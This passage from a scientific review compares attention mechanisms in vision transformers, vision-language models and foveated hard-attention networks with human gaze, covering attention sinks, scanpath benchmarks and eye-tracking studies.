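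In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 experiments with more networks. They confirmed the main findings for DINOv2 but found that patches with abnormally long vectors also occur in some small networks, so size can't be the whole cause. A patch can also attract a lot of attention without having a long vector. In one version of DINOv2, the attention map was full of spurious peaks while the map of vector lengths was much cleaner. They conclude that the cause is still unknown.

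In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) propose a cause they call lazy aggregation. Each label applies to a whole image, so the loss doesn't specify which patches the model should use to predict it. There are many background patches, and self-attention lets information move between any two patches. The easiest way to reduce the loss early in training may therefore be to spread information about the object into the background patches and collect it from there.

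One test of this was to find the patch whose output was most similar to the class token and check whether it lay on the labelled object. It did in 43% of images for a vision transformer trained with labels, compared with 68% for a convolutional network. The transformer's figure was low from the start of training and hardly changed as the model's accuracy improved. Adding registers removed the long vectors but left the figure at about 42%. On this account, the long vectors appear late and result from a bias that begins much earlier.

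Limiting self-attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller network raised the figure from 50% to 60%, but reduced accuracy from 72% to 64%. This supports the idea that long-range attention contributes to the problem. The drop in accuracy also shows that exchanging information with the background is partly useful, or at least hard to separate from something useful.

The same test gives 45% for a DINO network, although DINO's attention maps are clean and some of its heads follow faces. Attention weights show which patches the class token draws on in a particular head, while similarity shows which patches end up with content like the class token's. A network can therefore appear human-like on one measure and biased towards the background on the other.

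### Attention sinks in vision-language models

Similar patches occur in vision-language models, which take a picture and text as input and produce text. In most of these models, a vision transformer turns the picture into patch vectors, and a language model then processes them together with the words.

Language models show a similar pattern, putting much of their attention on a few tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. An attention head must distribute all its weight even when no token is relevant, and weight placed on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little to the head's output.

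*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing for pictures. Whether the word was "knife" or "cup", the model tested attended strongly to the same irrelevant patches, which had extreme values in the same few vector entries as the language model's start marker. Removing these patches had little effect on the answers. *DEX-AR* (2026) adds that such patches have a negligible influence on the particular word a model predicts. They are a clear example of attention weights not matching measures of what affected the output.

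Some sinks do carry information. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) showed that high-norm patches from the vision transformer can pass into the language model and become sinks there, separate from the ones the language model creates. When the researchers had the language model translate these patches into words, the words often named the main object in the picture. Using only these patches worked well for questions about a simple image as a whole, while removing them helped with questions about details.

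*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. It counted a patch as a sink if the patch received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention on the image and lay outside the object in question. In seven of ten models, sinks received between about a quarter and four fifths of that attention. The language model seemed to affect this share more than the vision transformer did. Sinks received 2% of the attention on the image in one model and 24% in another that had the same vision transformer but a different language model.

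In every model with sinks, the sink patches had keys pointing in nearly the same direction as the key of the text's own sink, so a query that matches the text's sink also matches these patches. In four of the models, removing the component in that direction from the sink patches' keys caused the patches to lose their attention. Giving the text sink's key to eight random patches caused those patches to receive more than 90% of the attention on the image.

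Cleaning the maps this way sent the attention back to the text's sink and changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. The most-attended patch, which had never fallen on the object the question was about, now did so in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. The object had not gained any attention. The original map already contained information about its location, but a few larger weights had hidden it.

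Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the information in sink patches, which seems to contradict the evidence that some sinks are informative. But their main test used questions about small details, and Luo's team had also found that the sinks didn't help with those. The Gemma-4 models were an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question is too far from the text's sink to reach it. Image patches serve as sinks instead, the models use the information in them, and removing them changes the answers.

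The same problem affects networks that control robots. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes one whose attention maps were unreadable because of sinks. After its developers added registers and built artificial sinks into the attention layers, the maps followed the robot's grippers and objects such as a bag of popcorn it was reaching for. Early in training, the registers had not taken over the role of sinks on their own, so adding spare storage to a network doesn't guarantee that the network will use it.

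### Whether self-attention is attention

Some vision scientists think the name "attention" has misled people about these networks. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, argue that self-attention groups similar things rather than selecting some over others. They treat it mathematically as a form of relaxation labelling, an older technique that repeatedly adjusts the label of each part of an image to fit the labels of related parts.

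A small example shows how self-attention can produce grouping. Suppose three patches have the features 1, 0.8 and −1, and each patch uses this one number as its query, key and value. The first patch's attention weights on the three patches are then 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. After one round of self-attention, the features are 0.78, 0.72 and −0.56. The first two patches are now almost the same, and the third is still far from both.

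The example also shows why an odd item might not stand out. The third patch receives a total weight of only 0.17 from the other two, compared with 0.59 for the first patch and 0.55 for the second. In people, by contrast, a single red shape among black ones tends to draw attention. When Mehrani and Tsotsos gave vision transformers displays with one odd item, the networks generally gave more weight to the other items or the background. They also point out that human attention uses feedback from later stages of vision to earlier ones, while signals in a vision transformer only run forwards.

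The argument from feedback is less convincing. The convolutional network that learned to use a spatial cue also had no feedback, yet it showed several effects that psychologists attribute to attention. Yamamoto's team go further and argue that the class token works like a top-down signal, because it queries all the patches and combines the results. But this happens within a single layer and doesn't change how earlier layers processed the image, so it resembles only part of what feedback does in the brain.

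Self-attention also doesn't have to favour similarity. In the example, queries and keys were the same number, but a real network learns a separate matrix for each and can learn to match dissimilar patches. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) analysed these matrices in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* and found that early layers in many networks attend more to similar patches, while later layers attend more to dissimilar ones. Dissimilar patches can provide context, as when the water around an object helps to identify it as a boat. Grouping therefore describes the early layers better than the late ones.

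The result for odd items also depends on training. Yamamoto and colleagues note that the earlier tests used networks trained with labels, whereas the key-point heads of their DINO networks, which were trained without labels, did pick out the odd item. They tested only five displays of this kind, so the finding needs more support, but it does show that the failure is not inherent in self-attention.

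There is good evidence that these networks group things much as people do. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026), Adeli, Ahn and colleagues showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots were on the same object. The students answered faster when they were, which suggests that attending to part of an object helps people select the rest of it. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the students' reaction times from a vision model's features at the two dots. Transformers trained with DINO methods gave the best predictions, better than transformers with the same architecture trained on labels. Making a label-trained network copy a DINO network's pattern of similarities between patches improved its predictions.

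This experiment used the patches' features rather than their attention weights, so it supports the claim about grouping but doesn't show that selection is absent. In people, grouping and selection work together. An earlier report on the same kind of experiment, *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans*, modelled human performance as attention that starts at one dot and spreads step by step through similar patches until it reaches the other. Grouping determines where attention can spread, but the starting point still has to be selected.

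The heads in the DINO networks show a similar division. Most of the late heads cover whole figures, as grouping would predict, while the key-point heads favour one place among several figures. When the class token draws mainly on that place, the rest of the image contributes less to the summary. This is a form of selection, even though the network still processes every patch. However, the network may not rely on this selection. If removing the key-point heads barely changed its output, they would resemble human gaze without serving the same function.

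## Networks that learn where to point a sharp centre of vision

Unlike vision transformers, some networks process only one small area of an image in sharp detail at a time and must choose which area. A bad choice can lead to a wrong answer, so training directly shapes how these networks choose. Engineers call this hard attention because the network picks one place instead of spreading weight over all of them.

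### Learning where to look from reward

Backpropagation can train self-attention because attention weights can change by small amounts. With hard attention, the network either looks at a place or doesn't, and the result doesn't show what it would have seen elsewhere. Backpropagation can't pass through such a step, as *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (2019) explains, so many researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries an action, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to repeat the action. This method gives noisier estimates of how the network should change.

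Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, introduced a design that many later models follow. To learn to recognise handwritten digits, their network goes through these steps for each training image:

1. A sensor cuts out square patches centred on the current place, each twice as wide as the last, and shrinks them all to the same number of pixels. The centre is therefore sharp and the surroundings are coarse.
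2. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, combines this glimpse with what it has already seen.
3. A small location network turns that state into coordinates, and the model picks its next place at random from near them.
4. After a fixed number of glimpses, the model names the digit. The reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
5. Training makes the chosen places more likely if the reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower.

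The last step uses a rule called REINFORCE. If R is the reward, b the expected reward and π(l) the probability of choosing the place l, the rule changes the parameters θ in proportion to:

(R − b) ∇θ log π(l)

Suppose a network chooses among three places with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and predicts a reward of 0.6. It samples the second place and then classifies the digit correctly, so the reward is 0.4 higher than predicted. If the network computes its probabilities with softmax, the rule raises the score of the second place by 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.28 and lowers the other two by 0.20 and 0.08. The probabilities become about 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19.

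Looking at the second place may not have helped, because the network might have recognised the digit from an earlier glimpse, or guessed. The rule rewards every glimpse in the sequence equally, so the network learns to favour the useful places only over many images. In self-attention, by contrast, a single image provides a gradient for every patch.

Mnih and colleagues trained only the location network from reward, and the rest of the network by ordinary backpropagation from the correct labels. Using two training signals stretches the definition of end-to-end learning, but both come from the same task and neither specifies where to look. A network given one 8-by-8-pixel glimpse at a random place misread 43% of the digits. The error fell to 1.3% with six glimpses at places the network chose, about the same as for a network that saw the whole image. Some of that improvement came from having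 more glimpses.

A reward of this kind can also teach a network to ignore a conspicuous object. Hazan, Harel and Meir (2017), in *Learning an Attention Model in an Artificial Visual System*, put a bright square to the right of every digit. Their network learned not to look at the square, and when only the square was in view, it looked to the left, where the digit had to be. When the square could be on any side of the digit, a network with only the square in view moved towards it and answered "1", which is right about a tenth of the time. The network had no built-in bias towards bright objects, so its response to the square depended on what the square's position indicated about the digit's.

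### How a fovea can emerge

The designers of these models chose to make the centre sharp. Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen (2016), in *Emergence of Foveal Image Sampling from Learning to Attend in Visual Scenes*, instead left this to training.

The usual explanation for the fovea is a shortage of nerve fibres. By this account, the human eye sends the brain roughly 300,000 distinct samples of an image. Packed at the finest spacing, they would cover only 5 by 5 degrees of the visual field, but if they were spread evenly over the whole field, even the largest letters on an optician's chart would be illegible. A sharp centre with a coarse surround is a sensible compromise, but this reasoning doesn't show that it is the best layout for any particular task.

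Cheung and colleagues' network had 144 sensors, initially arranged in an even 12-by-12 grid. Each sensor averaged the pixels around its centre, using weights that fell off smoothly like a normal distribution. Because a small change in a sensor's position or width caused only a small change in its output, backpropagation could train the layout, the eye movements and the recognition together, without reinforcement learning. After training, the layout was fixed and the network could only move it around, as a person moves an eye. The researchers compare the training to evolution and the movements to behaviour.

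The network had to name a handwritten digit hidden among fragments of other digits, using four glimpses. The loss counted errors after every glimpse, which rewarded finding the digit quickly. When the network could only shift its gaze, the sensors near the centre became small and tightly packed, and those further out large and widely spaced. This pattern was stronger when the digits varied from a third to three times their original size. When the network could also zoom, the sensors stayed much more uniform, and varying the size of the digits made no noticeable difference.

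| Network | Errors, digits of one size | Errors, digits of varying size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed even grid, can shift | 11.8% | 31.9% |
| Learned layout, can shift | 5.1% | 24.4% |
| Learned layout, can shift and zoom | 4.0% | 24.1% |

A fovea seems to do much the same job as a zoom lens. The network that couldn't zoom used its coarse surround to find the digit and its sharp centre to identify it, while the zooming network resized its whole grid to fit the digit. An eye can't zoom either, so a fovea is a good solution under these conditions, and the network learned this layout without a designer specifying it. But the digits were simple white shapes on black, and the experiment doesn't show that the same layout would be best for natural scenes.

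### Gaze strategies on photographs

In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) trained a foveated network on photographs. For each glimpse, the network samples the image at 64 by 64 points, arranged in rings that get further apart with distance from the fixation. It stores the results in a map of the scene, and a small policy network uses this map to choose the next fixation. Each fixation is rewarded according to how much it reduces the error on the task. Training used four glimpses, the first always at the centre.

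On ImageNet, the network identified 68.5% of objects correctly, compared with 63.7% for a version trained and tested with random fixations and 70.5% for a similar network given whole images. When Hassler and colleagues gave the learned fixations to the network trained on random ones, its accuracy rose only to 66.3%. So the first network had learned where to look and had also adapted its recognition to the views from those fixations.

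The designers could not get the best results by training everything together, because performance on the task dropped when the policy's training signal could also change the parts of the network that process the image. They therefore imposed a division of labour by blocking that signal, so that the task alone shaped the visual features and the policy learned only how to use them.

Networks that named objects fixated in a ring around the centre, while networks that labelled every pixel explored more widely. Both were less likely to return to a place just after looking at it, though that likelihood then partly recovered. People show a similar effect, called inhibition of return, which modellers have usually had to build in. Here it emerged without any penalty for looking at the same place twice, presumably because a second look adds little.

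The networks' gaze movements otherwise resembled people's only in part, so a fovea alone is evidently not enough to produce human-like movements. Like human viewers, the networks moved their gaze horizontally and vertically more than diagonally. But people made shorter movements, and tended to make a long jump to a new area followed by short movements within it, a pattern the networks lacked. In people, large eye movements also take longer and land less accurately, but in the networks they did not.

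Networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights also differed in where they fixated. Even given the same earlier fixations, their preferred next places were typically at least a fifth of the image's width apart. Many strategies can solve a task about equally well, so one trained network's resemblance to people could be partly luck.

### Staring at the centre

Comparisons of gaze must also account for people's tendency to look at the middle of a picture. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, studied scanpaths, the ordered sequences of places where a viewer looks. They used recordings of people recognising small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, in which the object usually fills the middle. A policy that stayed fixed on the centre for all 12 steps of every picture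 scored surprisingly well on four standard measures of similarity to human scanpaths.

To allow for this, they rescale each of the four measures so that staring at a corner scores 0 and a perfect copy of the human scanpath scores 1, then subtract the rescaled score for staring at the centre. The final score is the average of the four differences plus a bonus of at most 0.1 for moving around as people do.

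By this score, the most human-like network had a small sharp patch with a moderately wide, coarse surround. It scored 0.029 and named 58.5% of objects correctly. The most accurate network had no surround and named 65.3% correctly, but scored only 0.006. The best network still moved its gaze less than half as far as people did, and the main comparison used a single training run for each setting. This is weak evidence for any particular ideal amount of peripheral vision, but good evidence that a more accurate network can have a less human-like gaze.

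The same researchers examined that trade-off in *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026). They argue that a network with a powerful image processor can recognise an object from almost any glimpse, so training no longer rewards looking in informative places. Their model adds two controls. One makes its choice of fixation more random when its recent errors depart from their long-term average. The other regulates how much each new glimpse changes its estimate of what the object is. With a convolutional processor but neither control, the network was 70.0% accurate and scored −0.023 for human likeness. The full model was 79.8% accurate and scored 0.064, so accuracy and human likeness don't always conflict.

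EVA's score looks less impressive beside the results for staring, if both papers applied the measures in the same way:

| Measure | Staring at a corner | Staring at the centre | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path (lower is better) | 2,024 | 702 | 856 |
| Match between the sequences | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Density of human gaze at the chosen places | −0.05 | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| Separation of fixated from other places (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

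Always looking at the centre scores better than EVA on two of the four measures. With these numbers, the formula gives EVA an average of about −0.02 before the bonus, so its positive score would come from moving around in a human-like way rather than from choosing more human-like places. On pictures like these, it is hard to tell from gaze data whether a network has learned what people look at. A better test needs larger scenes with the important things spread out.

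### An agent rewarded for understanding scenes

The most ambitious test so far comes from Miguel Eckstein's laboratory in Santa Barbara, which also trained the convolutional network that learned to use a spatial cue. It concerns free viewing, when people look at a picture with no particular task. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025) gave 200 people one of four instructions: view the pictures freely, describe the scene, count objects or search for an object. With fixations on people excluded, maps of where free viewers looked correlated at 0.54 with maps from the description task, 0.42 with those from counting and 0.32 with those from search. Murlidaran and Eckstein concluded that people look around mainly to understand what is happening.

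If so, an agent with human-like eyesight that learns to understand scenes should come to look where people look. Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) built such an agent for *Why We Look Where We Look*. They trained it without data on human fixations. It has three parts.

The first is a simulated fovea, which blurs the image more with distance from where the agent has looked. At θ degrees from the nearest fixation so far, the remaining resolution is:

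R = α / (α + θ)

Twenty people described pictures after seeing them for only two or four fixations. The researchers set α to 0.63 so that the model, following the same fixations, described the pictures as accurately as those people did. This value leaves about 6% of full resolution at 10 degrees.

The second part is Ovis2.5, a vision-language model that other researchers had already trained. It receives the blurred image and describes in one sentence what is happening. Its weights never change. The third part, a small convolutional network, is the only one that learns. It takes the model's internal vectors for each part of the image and gives a probability to each position in a 20-by-20 grid. The agent makes four fixations, with a separate small network for each.

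The reward is based on ten descriptions that the model writes of the blurred image and ten that it writes of the sharp one. Another language model turns each description into a vector, and the similarity between the two sets measures how much the agent has understood. A fixation earns a reward only if it raises the similarity above its previous best. For example, if the similarity is 0.5 at the start and 0.7, 0.65 and 0.8 after the next three fixations, their rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0.1, before a rescaling that makes rewards comparable across pictures. Training used REINFORCE and 24,000 photographs.

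For the test, 50 people looked at 147 new pictures for two seconds each, starting, like the agent, from a point below the centre. Both the agent and the human viewers tended to look first at the centre. They looked at people more than anything else, often looked at text, and favoured objects that someone in the picture was holding or looking at. In pictures without people, they preferred objects that mattered to the meaning of the scene, which the researchers identified by deleting each object and measuring how much a model's description changed.

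The researchers also trained agents with the same parts for other tasks. One had to describe the smallest human-made object in the scene, and another had to classify the scene, for example as a beach or a road. Both looked less at people, text and important objects, and matched human viewers less well:

| Model | Separation of fixated from other places | Correlation with the human map |
|---|---|---|
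| Agent trained to understand scenes | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Agent trained to classify scenes | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Agent trained to search | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| GBVS, based on visual salience | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Itti–Koch, based on visual salience | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| DeepGaze, trained on human fixations | 0.93 | 0.63 |

DeepGaze was much better at predicting exactly where people looked. The scene-understanding agent was closer on how often people looked at each kind of thing, partly because DeepGaze had learned from people viewing pictures for longer and overestimated the early looks at people and text. The agent's advantage over the other models also held for 40 pictures that thousands of adults viewed in another laboratory's study.

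Where the agent looked depended on its eyesight as well as its task. Murlidaran and colleagues retrained it with α at 20, which leaves 67% of full resolution at 10 degrees, and at 0.2, which leaves 2%. Both versions looked less at text and important objects than people did. They conclude that human gaze reflects the interaction between having a fovea and trying to understand.

The result with better peripheral vision is less informative than it seems, because an agent that already sees nearly everything sharply gains little from any fixation and so has little reward to learn from. They argue that looking at the centre first is efficient because it brings every part of the picture as close to the fovea as possible, and they point out that this central bias weakened when peripheral vision improved. But the bias could also come from the photographs the agent learned from, since photographers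 tend to put important things in the middle. An agent that had learned this habit would also have less reason to look at the middle once it could see it well from elsewhere.

Shared central bias may have raised the agent's scores in the table, since the researchers compared the agent with random fixations and not with a policy of staying near the centre. The bias is less likely to explain the differences between the three agents, which all started from the same place and saw the same pictures. The researchers put the salience models at a disadvantage by choosing pictures in which the most conspicuous region was away from the important one. They also trained five copies of the main agent but only one of each agent with another task. FoAViS networks varied considerably from run to run, so more copies of the other agents would make the comparison more reliable.

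### What the agent took from people

Nobody gave the agent a preference for people. Whether this suggests that humans don't need a built-in preference depends on how much the agent already had from humans when its training began.

Most of the agent's tendency to look at people came through the vision-language model. Such models learn from huge numbers of pictures and sentences produced by people, who often write about other people. A description of a man mending a bicycle in a street will mention the man and the bicycle before the paving stones. The reward was highest when the agent could reproduce the description of the sharp image, so it favoured looking at whatever a human writer would probably mention. If humans have an innate interest in people, that interest has shaped those sentences, and the agent could have acquired it from them.

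The training set was also weighted towards people. A third of the photographs came from a collection of human activities and another third from a collection of people showing emotions. From each collection, the researchers took the pictures that the model described worst when only a corner was sharp. They also simulated a closer viewing distance during training, so that faces would appear about as large as strangers' faces do in everyday life.

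Pretrained knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the agents trained to search and classify had the same vision-language model, photographs and blur as those trained to describe scenes, so the task made the difference. But human habits of description also have the most influence on describing a scene in a sentence, and little influence on naming the smallest object.

Murlidaran and colleagues tried a reward that doesn't need the sharp image. The agent received it for making the model more certain of the next word in its descriptions, and its fixations matched people's at least as well. This makes the learning more realistic, since children rarely get a correct description of what they are about to look at. But the reward still depends on the same model's certainty about words. The researchers doubt that language is essential, because people who never acquire a language presumably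 learn to look at scenes efficiently too. They expect visual representations aligned with the meanings in language to work as well, but that alignment could carry over the same human interests.

Evolution can't have given people a preference for looking at writing, but they look at it anyway, so a strong and widespread habit of gaze can come from learning what is informative. The agent shows how this could happen once a viewer can read. Viewers could also learn to look at people in pictures this way, but the agent can't establish that while it learns what is informative from human sentences. FoAViS learned from photographs and category labels alone, which is much less human input, but the comparison with human viewers measured the size and direction of eye movements, not whether they landed on people. One could test the idea by training such a network on a goal that involves no labels or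 language, such as predicting the next few seconds of a video, and counting how often it looks at people.

The human viewers in these comparisons were also mostly adults. Linka, Karimpur and de Haas (2025) studied thousands of people aged 5 to 72 in *Protracted development of gaze behaviour*, whose recordings provided the 40 additional pictures. Gaze towards faces, text and touched objects kept changing into adolescence, as did the central bias. They suggest that adult gaze takes about two decades of visual experience to develop. *Semantic content outweighs low-level saliency in determining children’s and adults’ fixation* instead emphasises that looking at faces appears so early that it seems largely innate. Both views fit the two-process theory, in which an early bias towards faces gets learning started. The agent models the end of that learning and has little bearing on what newborns do.

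The agent's largest error concerned faces. It looked at people less often than human viewers did, and it tended to look at their bodies, while humans looked at their heads. When the model was asked to identify the people in the picture and how they felt, as well as what was happening, the agent looked at people about as often as humans did, but still tended to look at their bodies. Murlidaran and colleagues attribute the error to the small vision-language model, which is worse at faces than people are, and to the simple blur, which leaves out how nearby shapes interfere with each other in peripheral vision. The same gap would appear if people were also drawn to faces for reasons other than understanding the scene, whether that pull is innate or learned in infancy. Repeating the experiment with a model that recognises faces as well as people do would help to decide between these explanations.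 If the agent still looked at bodies, people would probably have other reasons for looking at faces besides understanding the scene.

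## Vision-language models and people describing the same pictures

The agent that Murlidaran and colleagues trained had to choose which part of a picture to see sharply. Most vision-language models process the whole picture at once but still give some parts more weight than others as they generate text. Researchers can compare those weights with human gaze by giving people and models the same pictures and task.

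In 2016, Abhishek Das and colleagues compared people's attention with that of networks in visual question answering, where a network answers a written question about a picture. The two matched poorly. In captioning, a later study found that learned attention matched people's less well than a simple salience model did. The networks in such studies differed in many ways at once, so it was hard to tell what caused the mismatch. For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) therefore trained four captioning models that differed only in their main components.

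### Four captioning models

A captioning model has an encoder, which turns the picture into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time, reweighting those vectors for each word. Christian and colleagues built four models by pairing each of two encoders, a CNN and a vision transformer, with each of two decoders, a Transformer and an LSTM (long short-term memory). The encoders produced one vector for each of 196 places on a grid. The LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network that carries a running summary from one word to the next.

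Both encoders were pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers then trained all four models on the same roughly 414,000 picture-caption pairs, using a loss computed only on the caption words. They later fine-tuned the models on 3,299 captions in which people described what someone in a photograph was paying attention to.

Forty-nine students viewed 200 new photographs, each with at least one person in it, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the describing task, 22 students described the whole scene. In the social task, the other 27 chose a person in the picture and said what that person was attending to. The researchers averaged each model's attention weights over the words of its caption and correlated the resulting map with each student's gaze. A Transformer decoder has 32 attention heads, so they used the one that matched gaze best, using some pictures to choose it and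 others to score it.

Models with LSTM decoders reached 81–89% of the average correlation between two students, and models with Transformer decoders reached 47–74%. The type of decoder explained 43% of the variance in these scores, and the type of encoder explained 9%. But the decoders also differed in size and depth (the LSTM had one layer and the Transformer four), so the way they compute attention may not be the cause of the difference in scores.

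The LSTM models' attention was hardly selective, covering about 195 of the 196 places by an entropy-based measure, compared with 91 to 148 for the Transformers and 18 to 26 for people. A map this even can still score well because the correlation uses only ranks, and weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 have the same ranks as weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The maps are averages over whole captions, so attention for single words may have been more focused. Even so, a decoder that weights every place almost equally receives roughly an average of the whole picture.

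The models also differed in how much their attention changed with the task. The students' average maps for the two tasks correlated at 0.66. The LSTM models' maps changed less, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.77, and the Transformers' changed much more, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.35. Christian and colleagues count the Transformers' larger change as a similarity with people, but by these numbers the LSTM models were closer to the students. The measure also doesn't show whether the models' attention moved to the same places as people's did. And the students switched tasks when instructed, whereas the models had to be retrained.

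### What a percentage of human agreement means

The students agreed only weakly with each other, with an average correlation between pairs of 0.27 in the social task and 0.25 in the describing task. A score of 89% in the describing task is therefore a correlation of only 0.22, or about 5% of the variation in the ranks.

A model could score higher than the agreement between two people, although the researchers call that agreement an upper bound. Suppose that each student's gaze map is a pattern common to everyone plus individual noise. If two students' maps correlate at ρ, a perfect map of the common pattern would correlate with each student's at √ρ, because only one of the two maps would contain noise. With ρ = 0.25, that is 0.5, or 200% of the agreement between students. On this simple assumption, the best model achieved a little under half of the maximum possible score, and the worst about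 a quarter.

Some very simple maps came close to 100%. The researchers tested a map of where the students had looked on the other 199 pictures, which contains no information about the picture being tested, and a map of the outlines of the people in the photograph. They also tested maps of edges and of visual salience, and the attention of two much larger models, Molmo and Qwen3.5, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. They then repeated the analysis after correcting for the shared tendency to look at the middle of a picture.

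| Map | Social task | Describing task | Social, centre removed | Describing, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT with LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN with Transformer | 74% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT with Transformer | 57% | 47% | 52% | 36% |
| Average gaze on other pictures | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Outlines of people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |
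| GBVS (salience) | 76% | 92% | 20% | 21% |
| Spectral residual (salience) | 68% | 77% | 60% | 72% |
| Edges | 67% | 80% | 53% | 66% |
| Molmo | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |

In the describing task, average gaze on other pictures scored higher than all four trained models. GBVS did too, but its maps were nearly identical to a central blob, and the correction removed most of its score. The correction also reduced the LSTM models' advantage over the Transformers, but most of it remained. Among the models with LSTM decoders, the CNN no longer had an advantage over the vision transformer in the describing task after the correction.

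Christian and colleagues conclude that their best model captures something that salience models do not, and the results of the social task support this. But in the describing task, a plain map of edges matched gaze better than any of the four models once the centre was removed. The comparison slightly favours the simple maps, because the researchers blurred them by whatever amount gave the best score and left the models' maps unblurred. Blurring the models' maps raised their uncorrected scores by 4 to 14 percentage points. Still, learning to write captions seems to have added little to the models' match with the gaze of people describing a scene.

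Molmo's uncorrected scores are similar to those of the best small models, but it keeps much more of its match with people when the centre is removed. Qwen3.5 is larger than Molmo and did much worse, so scale alone doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3.5's attention maps were coarser, with 64 positions compared with Molmo's 784, and attention sinks can distort the maps of any such model.

The outlines of people matched gaze well in both tasks. As with the scene-understanding agent, any preference the captioning models have for people may come from the human-written captions they learned from.

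### Attention maps and brain activity

Christian and colleagues also tested whether the models' attention maps could predict brain activity. They used fMRI scans of eight people, each of whom had viewed about 1,000 photographs while keeping their eyes on the centre and reporting whether they had seen each picture before. For every point on the visual cortex, a regression predicted the response to a picture from the 196 weights in a model's map.

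Predictions were worst in the parietal cortex, which helps assign priority to places in the visual field, although the researchers had expected them to be best there. They were better in early visual areas and in areas that respond to objects. The type of encoder made a clear difference, with the CNN ahead, while the type of decoder made almost none overall, the reverse of the result for gaze. In early visual cortex, a map of edges predicted activity better than the trained models did.

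These results are weak evidence about attention. Much of the visual cortex is a map of the visual field, so any map that marks where objects or edges are should predict some of its activity, whether or not the person attended to them. The people in the scanner also did a different task from the models and could not move their eyes. Christian and colleagues suggest that activity in the parietal cortex might match the models better if people described the pictures and looked around freely.

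### Answering questions with and without time to look

A model can also resemble people in what it gets right and wrong. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, collected answers from 153 people to 960 questions about pictures, taken from ten standard tests. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for an eye movement, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before the picture or only afterwards. With two possible answers to each question, online participants were right this often:

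| | Picture shown for 80 ms | Picture shown as long as wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Question only after the picture | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before the picture as well | 68.7% | 81.0% |

Knowing the question in advance added 1.8 percentage points when people had only a glimpse and 5.2 when they had time to look. People can direct covert attention during a glimpse, but most of the benefit of knowing what to look for evidently requires more time, probably because people can then move their eyes.

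Whether models do better than people depends on which of these conditions counts as human performance. Of 20 models, 13 beat people who only glimpsed the picture and didn't know the question, but only six beat people who knew the question and had time to look. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 93.5% correctly. Some of the models' advantage came from participants being unable to zoom in on the screen. Most of the questions that strong models got right and people got wrong came from three tests, two of which were built around fine detail in large pictures.

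Kang and colleagues also examined which questions each model missed. Six of the models were dual encoders, which turn the picture into a vector before they receive the question, so the question can't influence what they take from the picture. Their errors overlapped most with those of people who had only a glimpse, but for most of these models the overlap was no greater than their low accuracy would predict. The other 14 models process the picture and question together. The errors of the stronger ones overlapped most with those of people who had time to look, and for nine of the 14 the overlap was greater than accuracy would predict. Access to the question may therefore give a model some of the benefit that people get from directed looking. But the two kinds of model also differ in size and training, and even the best match between a model and people was modest.

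The study included webcam recordings of 20 people's gaze, which was more concentrated when they knew the question before seeing the picture. In a sample of four models, those that process the question with the picture also had more concentrated maps of the pixels that influenced their answers, but this difference did not hold across eleven models. The researchers compared only how concentrated the gaze and maps were, not whether they were concentrated in the same places.

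### Visual search

In visual search, a target with a unique colour seems to pop out however many distractors there are, but people take longer to find a target defined by a combination of features as distractors are added. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) tested three models and 90 people on such displays. GPT-4o, the best model, chose the correct quarter of the image for a clearly larger circle in 83% of trials, regardless of the number of other circles. When it had to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour, it did worse as more 5s appeared.

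GPT-4o was also better at finding a ball lit from below among balls lit from above (73%) than the reverse (55%). People showed the same bias, which psychologists attribute to an assumption that light comes from above. The model presumably learned its bias from its training data, so an assumption about the physical world can influence search without being innate.

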